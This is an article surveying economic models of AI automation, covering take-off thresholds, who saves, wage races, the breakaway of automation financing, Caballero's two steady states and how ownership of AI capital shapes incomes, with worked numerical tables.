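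The word "misery" needs some qualification, because long-run output is still 25% higher than before the improvement. The figures imply that later generations consume 60% less in youth and 59% more in old age. By Sachs and Kotlikoff's welfare measure, this is a 20% loss.

In the model, wages fall whatever the exponent on skills, but long-run welfare and output fall only for some values. The equations imply that long-run welfare is proportional to m^((1−3α)/2), where α is now the exponent on skills. With α = 1/3, the lower wage and the higher return on saving would cancel out exactly, and with any smaller α later generations would gain. Sachs and Kotlikoff print an exponent of 0.5, but their results match 0.4. With 0.5, long-run output would have fallen by about 20%, and Trammell and Korinek, who use 0.5 in a simplified version, find that output falls.

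The more important assumption is that the old reinvest nothing. Since capital lasts for one period, growth takes off here if s_K times the gross return exceeds 1. The improvement in machines raises the gross return from 5.1 to 20.3 per generation. By this calculation, the old would have needed to reinvest 20% of their capital income to sustain growth before the improvement, but only 5% after it. With that 5% reinvested, the improved machines would make output grow without limit, whereas they impoverish later generations when the old reinvest nothing.

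Sachs and Kotlikoff's own remedy works in a similar way. The government takes about a fifth of the machines from the generation that receives the windfall. It reinvests enough of the income from these machines to maintain the stock and pays the rest to each generation of young people. Later generations' welfare rises to 16.4, nearly three times the original level, and the taxed generation is still better off than if machines had never improved.

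*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2017) finds a similar pattern in a model of software. High-tech workers write code, and firms combine code with capital to produce goods. Low-tech workers provide services. The technological improvement raises the share of code that survives into the next generation from zero to 70%. Programmers first enjoy a boom because their code is worth more. As old code accumulates, firms need fewer programmers, wages fall and the young have less to invest. The young also use part of their saving to buy the rights to old code, which leaves less for new capital.

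Benzell and colleagues run the simulation with a low and a very high saving rate among the young:

| Change from the starting level | Young save 20% | Young save 95% |
|---|---|---|
| National income at its peak | +16% | +41% |
| National income in the long run | −13% | +18% |
| Wages in the long run | −32% | −1% |
| Capital in the long run | −65% | −35% |

Saving 95% of wages turns the long-run loss into a gain, but few people save that much, and capital still shrinks. In a related model from *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), harm is also more likely when saving is low. In some versions, small improvements in robots reduce long-run welfare while large ones increase it.

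Benzell and colleagues suggest that the process may have begun, noting that US capital per worker fell by 0.5% a year between 2011 and 2015, the longest such decline on record. This is weak evidence because employment was recovering from a deep recession in those years, and a growing workforce reduces capital per worker whatever happens to saving.

### When owners save

Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) assume nearly the opposite in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, where only capitalists and skilled workers save. When robots reduce the wages of unskilled workers, income moves from people who would have spent all of it to people who invest some of it. Automation raises growth and inequality in a wide range of versions of the model. In the benchmark version, real wages fall at first and eventually rise, but the recovery can take generations.

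The two groups of models therefore differ mainly in who saves. In both, robots compete with workers and push wages down, at least for a time. This shrinks the capital stock if saving comes out of wages, but speeds up accumulation if saving comes out of capital income.

Trammell and Korinek think the evidence supports Berg and colleagues. People who live mainly on wages currently save a smaller fraction of their income than people who live mainly on capital, so a shift of income towards capital owners should, if anything, raise growth.

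Most growth models assume households that live forever, which amounts to assuming that parents care about their descendants and share the gains from automation through bequests. Kotlikoff disagrees with this assumption in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* and argues that there is hardly any evidence of such altruism in rich Western countries. Benzell and colleagues call the assumption that generations are selfish essential to their result.

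However, take-off can occur without altruism if enough capital income is reinvested for other reasons, such as an owner's early death, a company's dividend policy or the rules of a public fund. Kotlikoff considers owners who are too rich to spend everything, but expects them to move their wealth abroad and their heirs to spend it over time. If reinvesting 5% per generation can be enough, as in Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, the heirs would have to spend almost all of it for the pessimistic result to hold.

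### When people choose how much to save

Saving rates may also respond to automation. Better machines raise the return on capital. A higher return gives people a reason to save more, but it also lets them reach a given level of future wealth by saving less. Trammell and Korinek note that saving could rise or fall overall.

Economists usually model the choice with an Euler equation, which describes how someone who plans ahead spreads consumption over time:

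growth of consumption = (r − δ − p)/η

Here r − δ is the return on capital after depreciation, and p is impatience, the extra return people require to wait a year. The parameter η measures how strongly people dislike uneven consumption. When η is high, people postpone only a little consumption even if the return is large.

This rule removes the gap between the adoption and take-off thresholds. In a steady state without technical progress, consumption is constant, so r must equal δ + p. A machine worker is worth buying if it earns slightly more than that. Because the return no longer falls as machines accumulate, that same return also keeps consumption and capital growing forever. The range in which firms adopt machines but growth still levels off therefore comes from assuming fixed saving rates. Households that live forever and plan ahead would save enough in that range for growth to continue.

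Trammell and Korinek describe an extreme case based on work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. People initially own no capital and have no reason to save, because a unit invested today would return less than one unit later. If machines improve enough to make up for people's impatience, saving begins and output starts to grow. In this example, better machines raise growth only because they make saving worthwhile.

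In the 2025 revision of the survey, Trammell and Korinek ask whether people might save so little that growth never accelerates. Suppose that machines can replace all labour and that the return on capital, A, keeps rising at a constant rate g. Leaving wear aside, one unit invested at the start grows to

R = exp[(A₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

The exponent grows exponentially. If the return starts at 10% a year and increases by 2% of its own value each year, one unit becomes about 5,400 after 50 years and about 75 trillion after 100. At a constant 10%, it would become about 148 after 50 years and about 22,000 after 100.

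The Euler equation implies that people who face such returns raise their consumption in proportion to R^(1/η), apart from a correction for impatience. If η is constant, consumption therefore grows faster and faster, which is possible only if output does too. Saving cannot fall quickly enough to prevent this acceleration unless η increases without limit as people get richer, so that extra future consumption becomes almost worthless to them.

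The argument assumes that investors have an unlimited horizon, so it does not apply to Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, in which people have finite lives and save for their own old age. It also assumes that technology never stops raising the return on capital.

*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) goes furthest in treating saving as planned. In this interactive model of AI automation, investment in chips and research makes AI more capable, AI takes over more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. A single imaginary planner decides how much the economy saves and how to divide that saving between computing, research and other capital, to maximise the present value of a representative person's consumption.

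Since the planner controls all income, GATE has no separate saving rates for workers and owners, and a fall in wages cannot leave the economy short of investment. Epoch AI, a research group, chose this approach to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets will work. The model slows investment by making rapid expansion costly. Users can also add uncertainty about what AI will be able to do, which may discourage investment, or make the planner undervalue research. Its projections still describe an economy that saves the optimal amount for a given set of beliefs, and real households may save much less.

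*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates growth under artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can do. In the simulations, each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year once machines can do everything. Capital wears out at 10% a year, impatience is 4% and η is 2. By the Euler equation, the economy then grows at (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04)/2, or 18% a year.

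Korinek and Suh's formula implies that households must save 56% of output for the economy to grow 18% a year. At the start of the simulations, saving about 22% is enough to replace the capital that wears out. If households still saved 22% after full automation, growth would be 0.22 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 1% a year. The technology is the same in both cases, so households' choice to save more accounts for 17 of the 18 percentage points of growth.

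### The race between automation and accumulation

Korinek and Suh's main interest is in wages, which depend on how fast the economy saves compared with how fast it automates. In their task-based model, tasks complement one another and machines can do a share β of them. As long as capital is plentiful, people work only on tasks that machines can't do, and their scarcity keeps wages high. This requires

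K/L > β/(1 − β)

If automation outpaces capital accumulation, there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do. Some people then have to compete with machines on those tasks, and the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns. With ten units of capital per worker, this happens when β reaches 91%, however strongly the tasks complement one another.

Even before that point, automation affects wages in two ways. It raises output by letting abundant capital do more, which increases demand for the tasks people still do. It also crowds displaced workers into those tasks. Saving supports wages by adding capital. Korinek and Suh calculate the saving rate at which these effects exactly balance, leaving wear aside:

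s̃ = [β/(1 − β) + 1/(1 − σ) − (σ/(1 − σ))·x^((1−σ)/σ)] × (K/Y) × (growth rate of β)

Here x is the capital in each automated task divided by the labour in each remaining task. Wages rise if the saving rate is above s̃ and fall if it is below. This threshold is higher when automation is faster and when fewer tasks remain for people.

The required saving rate can rise steeply as automation advances or speeds up. At the start of Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines can do 61% of tasks, there are 4.6 units of capital per worker, and σ is 0.5. If machines take over another 2% of all tasks each year, the formula gives a required saving rate of 4% of output, on top of replacing worn-out capital. If machines could do 80% of tasks, with the same capital stock and pace of automation, the required rate would be 20%. At four times that pace, which would complete automation in about five years from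 the simulations' start, the 4% would become 17% and the 20% would become 80%.

For the long run, Korinek and Suh consider an economy in which people's share of tasks shrinks by a constant percentage each year but never reaches zero. Let G be the rate at which capital can grow when labour is not a constraint, 18% a year in their simulations. Wages then follow one of three paths:

| Yearly fall in people's share of tasks | With G = 18% and σ = 0.5 | Wages in the long run |
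|---|---|---|
| Up to (1 − σ)G | Up to 9% | Grow as fast as output |
| Between (1 − σ)G and G | 9% to 18% | Grow more slowly than output |
| Above G | Above 18% | Fall to the return on capital and stay there |

In the middle case, labour's share of income must fall to zero because wages grow more slowly than output. Korinek and Suh state that this share converges to one, which contradicts their growth rates. Faster automation helps workers up to the first limit and slows their wage growth beyond it.

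These limits depend heavily on households' willingness to save 56% of output. If they saved 22%, G would be 1%, and the limits would fall from 9% and 18% to 0.5% and 1%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the automation rate in US business is 1.7% a year, which is far below the higher pair of limits but above the lower pair. The same pace of automation could therefore produce fast wage growth or none, depending on how much households save.

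Korinek and Suh prove that if machines eventually do every task, the wage falls to the return on capital, however much households save. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. When it takes five years, wages collapse after about three.

Capital accumulation can reverse a collapse in wages if enough tasks remain for people. In another scenario, AI automates a large fraction of tasks within a few years, but people still do a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse at first because there is too little capital to go with the new technology. By about year nine, the capital stock has caught up, labour is scarce again and wages start growing again.

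A fixed input such as land or minerals removes this possibility, because households eventually stop adding capital while automation continues. In a simulation where the fixed input earns 10% of income and people's share of tasks never reaches zero, wages peak after about ten years and fall to the return on capital after 25 years.

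## When can automation finance its own expansion?

Automation moves income from workers to the owners of machines. This reduces the saving from wages that can finance further automation, but increases the saving from machine income. Edhan and Hellman use "breakaway" for the point at which automation can continue without any saving from wages.

### The breakaway surplus

Edhan and Hellman add artificial labour, Λ, to the production function as a third input. Artificial labour does the same kind of work as people, but it is also like capital, because people can own it, build more of it and invest the income from it. Physical capital combines with a mixture, M, of human and artificial labour:

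Y = K^α·M^(1−α), where M = ((1 − β)aL^ρ + βΛ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As before, β is the share of tasks that machines do, and a is how much AI helps people with the rest. (This version omits the constant exponent that Edhan and Hellman put on a.) Since ρ lies between 0 and 1, human and artificial labour are gross substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Owners of physical capital receive a fraction α of output. The rest pays for work, and a fraction q of that payment goes to the owners of artificial labour. If s_Λ is the saving rate out of artificial labour's income, the saving that doesn't come from wages is

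(s_K·α + s_Λ(1 − α)q)·Y

This saving has to cover the cost of continuing to automate, which includes replacing physical capital and artificial labour as they wear out, maintaining AI's ability to help people, and extending automation to new tasks at a required pace. The breakaway surplus is the saving minus this cost, and breakaway occurs when the surplus reaches zero.

Suppose that output is 100, physical capital's share of it (α) is 1/3, people save 30% of every type of income, and continuing to automate costs 22 a year. Physical capital earns 33.3, of which its owners save 10. Human and artificial labour together earn the other 66.7. If artificial labour earns a fraction q of that, saving from its income is 20q. The surplus is therefore 10 + 20q − 22.

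If artificial labour earns 30% of the income from work, the surplus is −6. Automation can continue because the economy as a whole saves 30, but 6 of the 22 it costs must come from the 14 that workers save. If artificial labour earns 60%, the surplus is zero and automation no longer needs workers' saving. With artificial labour's share still at 30%, a 37.5% rise in output would also close the gap if the cost of automation stayed the same.

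Breakaway depends heavily on the saving rate out of artificial labour's income. If that rate were 0.6, perhaps because AI companies reinvested most of their earnings, breakaway would already occur at a share of 30%. If it were 0.1, saving from outside wages could never exceed 16.7, and there would be no breakaway even if machines did all the work.

Edhan and Hellman hold the saving rate for each source of income fixed, which separates the effect of a shift in income from that of a change in behaviour. As in Kaldor's theory, the rates apply to incomes rather than to people, so a worker's dividends count as capital income. Automation that has reached breakaway can expand without saving from wages, but it may still need saving by workers who own shares.

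### Do AI companies pay for their own expansion?

Company accounts allow a rough comparison. Epoch AI tracks the operating cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, and their spending on property and equipment. According to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, Epoch AI found that the spending was growing by about 70% a year and the cash flow by about 23%, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

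Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reported at the end of October that the five biggest technology companies were spending more on AI than they brought in. Amazon generated $42.4 billion in the quarter to September and spent $77.3 billion, according to Moltzen (2026) in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*. Debt issued for the AI build-out had passed $680 billion by October.

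These shortfalls do not show that the economy is short of breakaway, because the companies are expanding much faster than is needed to maintain their equipment and automate at some minimum pace. Breakaway also depends on where the lenders' money comes from. A company that borrows from someone living on dividends is still using saving out of capital income, whereas one that borrows from a pension fund may be using saving out of wages. Moltzen lists pension funds, insurers, private lenders and banks as holders of the debt, so some of the money probably comes from wages, but the accounts don't show how much.

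### Why automation that lowers output can still help

Automating more tasks changes saving in two ways. It changes total output, which Edhan and Hellman call the output effect, and it gives artificial labour a larger share of income, which they call the income-composition effect.

In this model, automating more tasks can reduce output. It raises output only if artificial labour is more plentiful than human labour, after allowing for the help that AI gives people. Otherwise, automation moves tasks from an abundant input to a scarce one.

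This example assumes that σ is 2, AI does not make human workers more productive, and the stock of artificial labour is equivalent to 64% of the human workforce. As before, α is 1/3 and all saving rates are 0.3. If the share of automated tasks rises from 50% to 60%, output falls from 100 to 97.0. But artificial labour's share of the income from work rises from 44% to 55%, so saving from non-wage income rises from 18.9 to 20.3. Lower output reduces this saving by 0.6 (the output effect), and the shift in income away from wages increases it by 2.0 (the income-composition effect).

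In this example, the economy's total saving falls from 30 to 29.1 because workers save 2.3 less. Breakaway is closer only because the calculation leaves out workers' saving.

It is also unclear who would choose to automate in this way. A firm that hires both kinds of labour at market prices has no reason to pay for a change that makes the same inputs produce less. The income of those who own artificial labour does rise, from 29.6 to 35.3, so the result fits best where these owners also decide how firms use AI.

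### Does breakaway last?

An economy that reaches breakaway may not stay there, because the cost of automation can grow faster than the saving that pays for it. Edhan and Hellman call breakaway viable if the surplus, once it has reached zero, never becomes negative again. To test this, it is enough to check that whenever the surplus is exactly zero, the economy does not move in a direction that reduces it.

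In the simplest version of the model, the stocks of capital and artificial labour stay constant while automation advances. Each step must then raise saving by at least as much as it raises the cost of the next step. That cost is inversely proportional to the share of tasks left to people, so it doubles each time the share halves.

The table continues the previous example. Upkeep costs 16 a year, and extending automation at the required pace costs 3 a year when machines do half of all tasks.

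| Share of tasks automated | Output | Saving from outside wages | Cost of continuing | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 18.9 | 19.0 | −0.1 |
| 60% | 97.0 | 20.3 | 19.8 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 94.1 | 21.7 | 21.0 | +0.7 |
| 80% | 91.2 | 23.0 | 23.5 | −0.5 |
| 90% | 88.3 | 24.3 | 31.0 | −6.7 |

This economy reaches breakaway soon after machines take over half of all tasks and loses it when they do about 78%. At 80%, workers' saving of 4.3 can still fill the gap. At 90%, the whole economy saves only 26.5, which is too little to sustain automation at the required pace.

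The loss of breakaway comes entirely from the required pace of automation. In the table, machines must take over the same number of tasks each year even when few are left. Edhan and Hellman also allow the required pace to slow as automation advances. If it slowed in proportion to the tasks remaining, the cost would stay at 19, and the surplus at 90% automation would be +5.3 instead of −6.7. They suggest that the pace may reflect the appeal of investments outside automation, but the model doesn't determine it, so a calculation of whether breakaway lasts is only as reliable as the pace it assumes.

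### When more artificial labour raises workers' income

Adding to the stock of artificial labour always raises saving from outside wages. Workers' income may rise or fall. A 1% increase in artificial labour raises output by (1 − α)q percent, but it also reduces people's share of the income from work, by ρq percent. The net change in human labour income is

(1/σ − α)·q percent

Human labour income therefore rises if σ is below 1/α and falls if σ is above it. When α is 1/3, the threshold is 3. This σ measures substitution between human and artificial labour, so estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole don't show whether σ is above or below the threshold.

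Edhan and Hellman hold the stock of physical capital fixed in this calculation, and this assumption matters more than σ. The table starts from an economy in which α is 1/3 and artificial labour earns 30% of the income from work.

| σ between human and artificial labour | Human labour income if artificial labour doubles | If physical capital doubles too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4% | +31% |
| 3 | Unchanged | +26% |
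| 5 | −3% | +22% |
| Infinite | −8% | +15% |

If physical capital keeps pace with artificial labour, people's income rises at every value of σ. The 1/α result therefore applies mainly when an economy adds AI faster than it adds the buildings and equipment that AI and people use.

A larger stock of artificial labour also costs more to maintain. In the worked example with a surplus of −6, artificial labour earns 20 a year. If σ is 2, adding to the stock brings breakaway closer only if upkeep of the existing stock costs less than 5.3 a year, about a quarter of its earnings.

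These calculations hold the share of automated tasks fixed. If that share approaches 100%, human labour income depends on a race between automation and growth. When physical capital and artificial labour grow at the same rate g, human labour income eventually changes each year by roughly

g/σ + growth in AI's help to people − rate at which people's share of tasks shrinks

If σ is 2 and AI's help does not grow, 6% annual growth in both stocks keeps human labour income constant when people's share of tasks falls by 3% a year. If that share fell by 5% a year, human labour income and workers' saving would both shrink towards zero by 2% a year.

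Jobs can disappear more slowly than tasks because a job usually combines several of them. Suppose every job has ten essential tasks and automation reaches tasks at random. When machines do 90% of all tasks, 65% of jobs still need a person, and at 99% about 10% do. Close to full automation, the number of jobs that need a person and the share of tasks left to people shrink at the same rate. Average income in the remaining jobs can therefore hold steady or rise while total labour income, which workers' saving depends on, disappears.

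Edhan and Hellman also consider an investor who can keep using workers' saving but has to pay extra for outside finance, and who would find it expensive to stop using workers' saving quickly. The investor may start to withdraw while workers' saving is still worth more than it costs, because if wages are going to collapse, a gradual withdrawal that starts early is cheaper than a sudden one later. This decision is separate from breakaway, since an investor may want workers' saving without needing it.

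### Caballero's two steady states

In Edhan and Hellman's model, capital owners save the same fraction of their income however rich they become. In Caballero's model, richer owners accept a lower return on capital, so the same economy can have two stable steady states.

Caballero takes a task-based view of automation, in which AI capital does work that people used to do. As in Trammell and Korinek's model, the payout on capital falls as capital accumulates, until owners start to deploy machine workers. It then stays flat at

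d = αA((1 − α)m/α)^(1−α)

Caballero also limits the number of machine workers, and the payout starts to fall again once the economy reaches that limit.

Owners value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys. In a steady state, an owner with wealth W is content with a return of

R = p/(1 + θW)

where p is impatience and θ is the strength of the desire for wealth. As the economy accumulates capital, its owners become richer and the return they require falls. If θ were zero they would always require p, and there would normally be only one steady state.

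Caballero gives a numerical example to illustrate the mechanism, not to match any real economy. It sets α = 1/3, A = 0.3, p = 0.07, δ = 0.05, θ = 1 and m = 0.42, and limits machine workers to 0.167 units of capital. While owners are deploying machine workers, the flat payout gives them a return of 2.86% a year after depreciation. They require more than that when the capital stock is small and less when it is large. The two returns are equal at the minimum installed stock, K_M:

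K_M = (1/(θQ̄))·(Q̄p/(d − Q̄δ) − 1)

Q̄ is the price at which investment just replaces worn-out capital. The capital stocks in the table come from Caballero, and the other figures follow from the model's equations.

| | Lower steady state | Minimum installed stock | Upper steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1.150 | 1.280 | 1.534 |
| Output (lower state = 100) | 100 | 103.7 | 110.8 |
| Wage (lower state = 100) | 100 | 101.2 | 103.5 |
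| Workers' share of income | 66.7% | 65.0% | 62.3% |
| Interest rate | 3.04% | 2.86% | 2.56% |

At the lower steady state, firms use no machine workers. With 3.5% more capital, wages would be high enough to make machine workers profitable, but owners at that level of wealth require a higher return than the extra capital would earn. When capital exceeds K_M, owners are rich enough to accept a return below 2.86%, so they keep investing until the limit on machine workers brings the return down. Without that limit, the return would never fall and there would be no upper steady state.

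With the other parameters unchanged, the two stable states coexist only when machine productivity is between about 0.40 and 0.43. Below this range, machines earn too little to sustain the upper state. Above it, machine workers are worth buying even at the lower steady state, so that state disappears and the economy can move up without help. A higher limit on machine workers would extend the range downwards, but no lower than 0.21. Caballero's mechanism therefore applies to machines that fall short of the adoption threshold but would be worth using in a richer economy.

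### Why rational investors stay at the lower state

Investment in the model depends on Q, the market price of installed capital relative to the cost of building it, which economists call Tobin's q. The capital stock grows at a rate of

ψ·ln Q − δ

where ψ measures how strongly investment responds to the price. The steady-state price, Q̄, is 1.13 in the example, and it is the same in both stable states. The upper state has more capital, not more expensive capital, so an unusually high price can only be temporary.

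The economy can leave the lower state only if the price is above Q̄. At a price 10% above Q̄, capital would grow by 3.8% a year and pass K_M in just under three years. Investors who understood the model would know that the upper state exists, so it may seem that they could move the economy there by bidding up the price.

Caballero argues that rational investors could not move the economy from the lower stable state to the upper one by bidding up the price of capital. A rational price has to put the economy on a path to one of the stable states, and the path to the upper state starts only above K_M. If investors at the lower state bid up the price, either investment would eventually leave the owners nothing to consume, or the price would rise beyond what any return on capital could justify. Rational investors therefore keep the price at Q̄, and the economy stays at the lower state.

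The result that a boom connecting the two stable states must involve a mistake is less secure than the existence of the states themselves. It depends on assumptions about the shape of the paths between them, which Caballero checks in the numerical example but does not prove in general. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Caballero concluded instead that the move to the upper state was a rational response to shared optimism and that a loss of confidence could reverse it. That version also has two stable states, but it ties owners' consumption to their wealth by a simple rule, whereas in the July version owners consume whatever investment leaves over.

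### How a mistaken boom can succeed

In the July version, the move starts when investors overestimate the annual return on AI capital by an amount x. This raises the price of capital, which raises investment. If the capital stock passes K_M before the belief fades, the upper state can sustain itself. The capital remains after the price falls back.

At the lower steady state, investors' optimism is large enough only if they overestimate the annual return by at least 0.29 percentage points. Once the economy starts to deploy machine workers, the required overestimate is proportional to the remaining distance to K_M and reaches zero there.

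It also has to last long enough. Investors learn from actual returns, so their error shrinks over time:

xₜ = x₀/(1 + h₀t)

The parameter h₀ is the initial speed of learning. In both of Caballero's simulations, investors initially overestimate the return by 5 percentage points. This error takes 20 years to halve in the successful simulation, where h₀ is 0.05, but only one year in the failed one, where h₀ is 1. In the failed simulation, the economy falls short of K_M, the price crashes and the capital stock shrinks back to its original level. Caballero proves that if investors learn fast enough, no permissible degree of initial optimism will get the economy to K_M.

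The starting error is much larger than 0.29 points because a barely sufficient belief raises the price very little. Investment is then so slow that the belief fades before the economy reaches K_M.

The boom pushes interest rates up while it lasts, because optimistic investors compete for funds. Higher rates may matter more for AI companies now than a few years ago. Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026) points out that rising bond yields had little effect on the large cloud companies while they could pay for investment from their own cash, but that these companies have relied on outside finance since 2026. Markus' Academy's *Data Centers*, a summary of work by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, describes the same shift towards outside finance, through landlords, debt and private credit.

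In the long run, Caballero's model predicts lower interest rates, because wealthier owners require a smaller return. Caballero cites evidence from Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that yields on long-term US government bonds fall around major AI releases. Wachter and Wachter, by contrast, expect long-term growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk, and calculate that the risk-free interest rate would rise by about half a percentage point. Growth usually pushes interest rates up because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. This effect is absent once Caballero's economy reaches the upper state, because it then stops growing.

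### What if workers own capital?

Workers in Caballero's model own nothing and spend their whole wage. They cannot lose from the boom, because the wage never falls below its starting level. The wage first rises with the capital stock, stays flat while firms deploy machine workers, and rises again after the limit. If the boom fails, the wage falls back to its starting level. Owners finance the boom by consuming less, and they bear the loss when prices fall.

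The protection of wages depends on machine productivity, m, staying constant. With the same technology but without the limit, wages fall as m rises, so a boom that also produced better machines could hurt workers.

It also depends on the assumption that workers have no savings. In practice, pension funds and insurers hold some of the build-out's debt, so a crash could reduce workers' retirement income even if wages held up. The model has no unemployment either, so nobody loses a job when investment collapses.

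Multiple steady states can arise without Caballero's division between capitalists who own all the wealth and workers who have none. *Proof of Steady-State Multiplicity in Aiyagari* (2026) constructs an economy with at least three steady states in a standard model where the same people work, face uncertain incomes and save by owning capital. The example does not involve AI, and it proves only that such economies are possible.

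### A minimum scale of investment

*AI Investment and Economic Growth* (Suzusho, 2026) derives two possible outcomes from a different threshold. A firm's technology improves only if it spends more than a minimum fraction k of its output on AI. This minimum represents fixed requirements such as data systems, regulatory compliance and reorganisation. If a firm spends a fraction i, its productivity is multiplied by 1 + e(i − k), where e is the efficiency of the investment.

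Workers decide how much time to spend on education before they know whether firms will invest, so either expectation can be self-fulfilling. If workers expect investment, they study more, and their extra skills make AI more profitable. If they expect none, they study less, and firms may then have no reason to invest.

Spending exactly k is never profitable, because the firm pays the cost and its technology doesn't improve. Suzusho nevertheless makes a positive profit at exactly k the condition for the high-growth outcome, which is impossible under the model's profit equation. Firms need to spend enough above k to recover the whole outlay. For example, suppose e is 2, workers spend a fifth of their early working time in education, and a firm's later output, without AI, has a present value equal to its full-time early output. If k is 6%, a firm breaks even only when it spends 10%.

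Suzusho's k is each firm's rate of spending, whereas K_M is the whole economy's capital stock, so optimism plays a different role in the two models. In Suzusho's model, a change in expectations can bring about the high-growth outcome within a generation, and the expectations turn out to be right. In Caballero's July version, the expectations are wrong, and they must last until the economy has built enough capital to no longer need them.

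## How does ownership of AI capital change the outcome?

The take-off condition, s_K·r > δ, has no term for who owns AI capital. If all owners save the same fraction and earn the same return, one billionaire adds as much to the capital stock each year as a million small shareholders with the same total wealth, so transferring shares between them would not change the threshold. Ownership affects growth only if it changes something else, such as how much owners save, what return they can get, whether income leaves the country, or what the state does with its share.

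### Same growth, different incomes

Suppose machine productivity m in the earlier example economy suddenly rises from below the adoption threshold to 0.5. The economy then grows without limit, eventually at 1.7% a year, whoever owns the capital. But a person's income can depend heavily on ownership. The table, calculated from the take-off model, gives the income of a person who earns the average wage, just before and just after the change.

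| Capital owned, relative to the average | Income before | Income after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.67 | −50% |
| 34% | 1.55 | 1.55 | None |
| 100% | 1.98 | 3.26 | +65% |
| Ten times | 7.93 | 26.6 | +236% |

Someone with no capital loses half their income, while someone who owns about a third of the average amount breaks even. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* concludes that workers need to own part of the capital that replaces them, through shares, stock options or pay linked to profits.

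Most Americans own much less than a third of the average holding of shares and mutual funds. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) quotes Federal Reserve figures on these holdings for the third quarter of 2025. The third row and the last column below are calculated from those figures.

| Wealth group | Share of all equities | Average holding, relative to the overall average |
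|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 50.2% | 50 times |
| Next 9% | 37.2% | 4.1 times |
| Next 40% | 11.5% | 29% |
| Bottom 50% | 1.1% | 2% |

If all capital were distributed like equities, the average member of the third group would fall just short of breaking even, and the average member of the bottom half would have about a fifteenth of what they would need to break even. This overstates the problem somewhat, since capital also includes houses, which more people own. But AI companies may have fewer owners than companies in general, which would make the problem worse.

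### Owners who save more or earn more

Suppose now that owners differ. If a group saves a fraction s_i of its capital income and earns a return r_i, its capital grows each year by

s_i·r_i − δ

plus whatever the group saves from wages. Each group thus has a take-off condition of its own. Once the economy is growing without limit, the group with the highest s_i·r_i ends up with nearly all the capital.

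In Caballero's model, owners save more than workers, and Bayraktar's data suggest the same. The Federal Reserve estimates that Americans in the top fifth of incomes spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while everyone else spends 7.5 cents. Bayraktar combines these rates with the ownership figures and finds that a dollar of AI wealth adds about 1.6 cents to consumption. If everyone owned the same amount of equity, it would add 6.2 cents at the same spending rates. Spreading ownership would therefore probably reduce saving, at least until the new owners got used to being richer.

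A one-time redistribution of capital to people who save less slows growth for a while but does not raise the take-off threshold. Suppose that m is 0.5, so capital earns 33% a year before depreciation. Owners who save 40% of that income give half their capital to people who save 10%. Leaving wages aside, the original owners' remaining capital grows by 7.7% a year, while the recipients' capital shrinks by 2.3%. After 20 years the original owners hold 88% of the total. The economy still takes off at the same level of capability because the people who save most still own some capital. A permanent claim on owners' income can raise the threshold, as the public fund example below shows.

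Returns can also differ between investors. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that much AI wealth arises in private markets, which only large and sophisticated investors can enter. A sovereign ruler can buy direct stakes in many companies that are closed to someone saving through an ordinary retirement account.

Suppose that everyone saves 22% and m is again 0.5, but only some investors, the insiders, earn the full 33%. The outsiders earn 20% because intermediaries take the rest and spend it. The insiders' capital grows by at least 1.7% a year forever. The outsiders' saving from capital income is too small to replace the capital that wears out, and their saving from wages can sustain only about 12 units each, so their capital levels off there. The insiders' share of all capital then approaches 100%, even though everyone saves at the same rate.

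Trammell argues that the inequality caused by capital accumulation used to correct itself, and that advanced robotics and AI will probably end this self-correction. In the take-off model, it ends when firms start to use machine workers, because accumulation then no longer lowers returns or raises wages. A gap in returns can therefore keep widening the gap in wealth.

Unequal access has a smaller effect on growth than on inequality. If the intermediaries in the example reinvested 22% of their fees, the same share of income that everyone else reinvests, total saving and the take-off threshold would not change. Access would matter more for growth if the insiders had too little money to fund every good project and outsiders could not lend to them. Similarly, a company with market power may earn large profits at the expense of other owners of capital, but the threshold changes only if its shareholders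 save a different fraction of those profits than those other owners would have.

### Ownership when households cannot insure themselves

Households in Bayraktar's own model have another reason to save, because they move at random between low-skilled and high-skilled work and cannot buy insurance against losing their skills. Automation lowers the pay of low-skilled workers and raises that of high-skilled workers. It also creates rents, which are the value of the work that machines take over minus the cost of automating it. Domestic households receive some of these rents in proportion to the capital each one owns, and the rest go elsewhere, for example to foreign investors.

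The fraction that reaches households is 45% in the main calculations, a benchmark that Bayraktar chose and did not estimate. Firms decide how far to automate. Bayraktar compares the long-run result with the same economy without automation, under two sets of assumptions.

| Change from no automation | Adverse scenario | Productivity-led scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | −20% | +63% |
| Output | −22% | +44% |
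| Consumption | −51% | +18% |

Ownership cannot explain any of the difference between the adverse and better outcomes, because both calculations use the same 45% ownership figure. Bayraktar's summary nevertheless lists narrower ownership among the causes of the adverse outcome and broader ownership among the causes of the better one. The scenarios differ because, in the adverse one, automation displaces much more low-skilled work, makes existing capital obsolete faster and improves productivity less.

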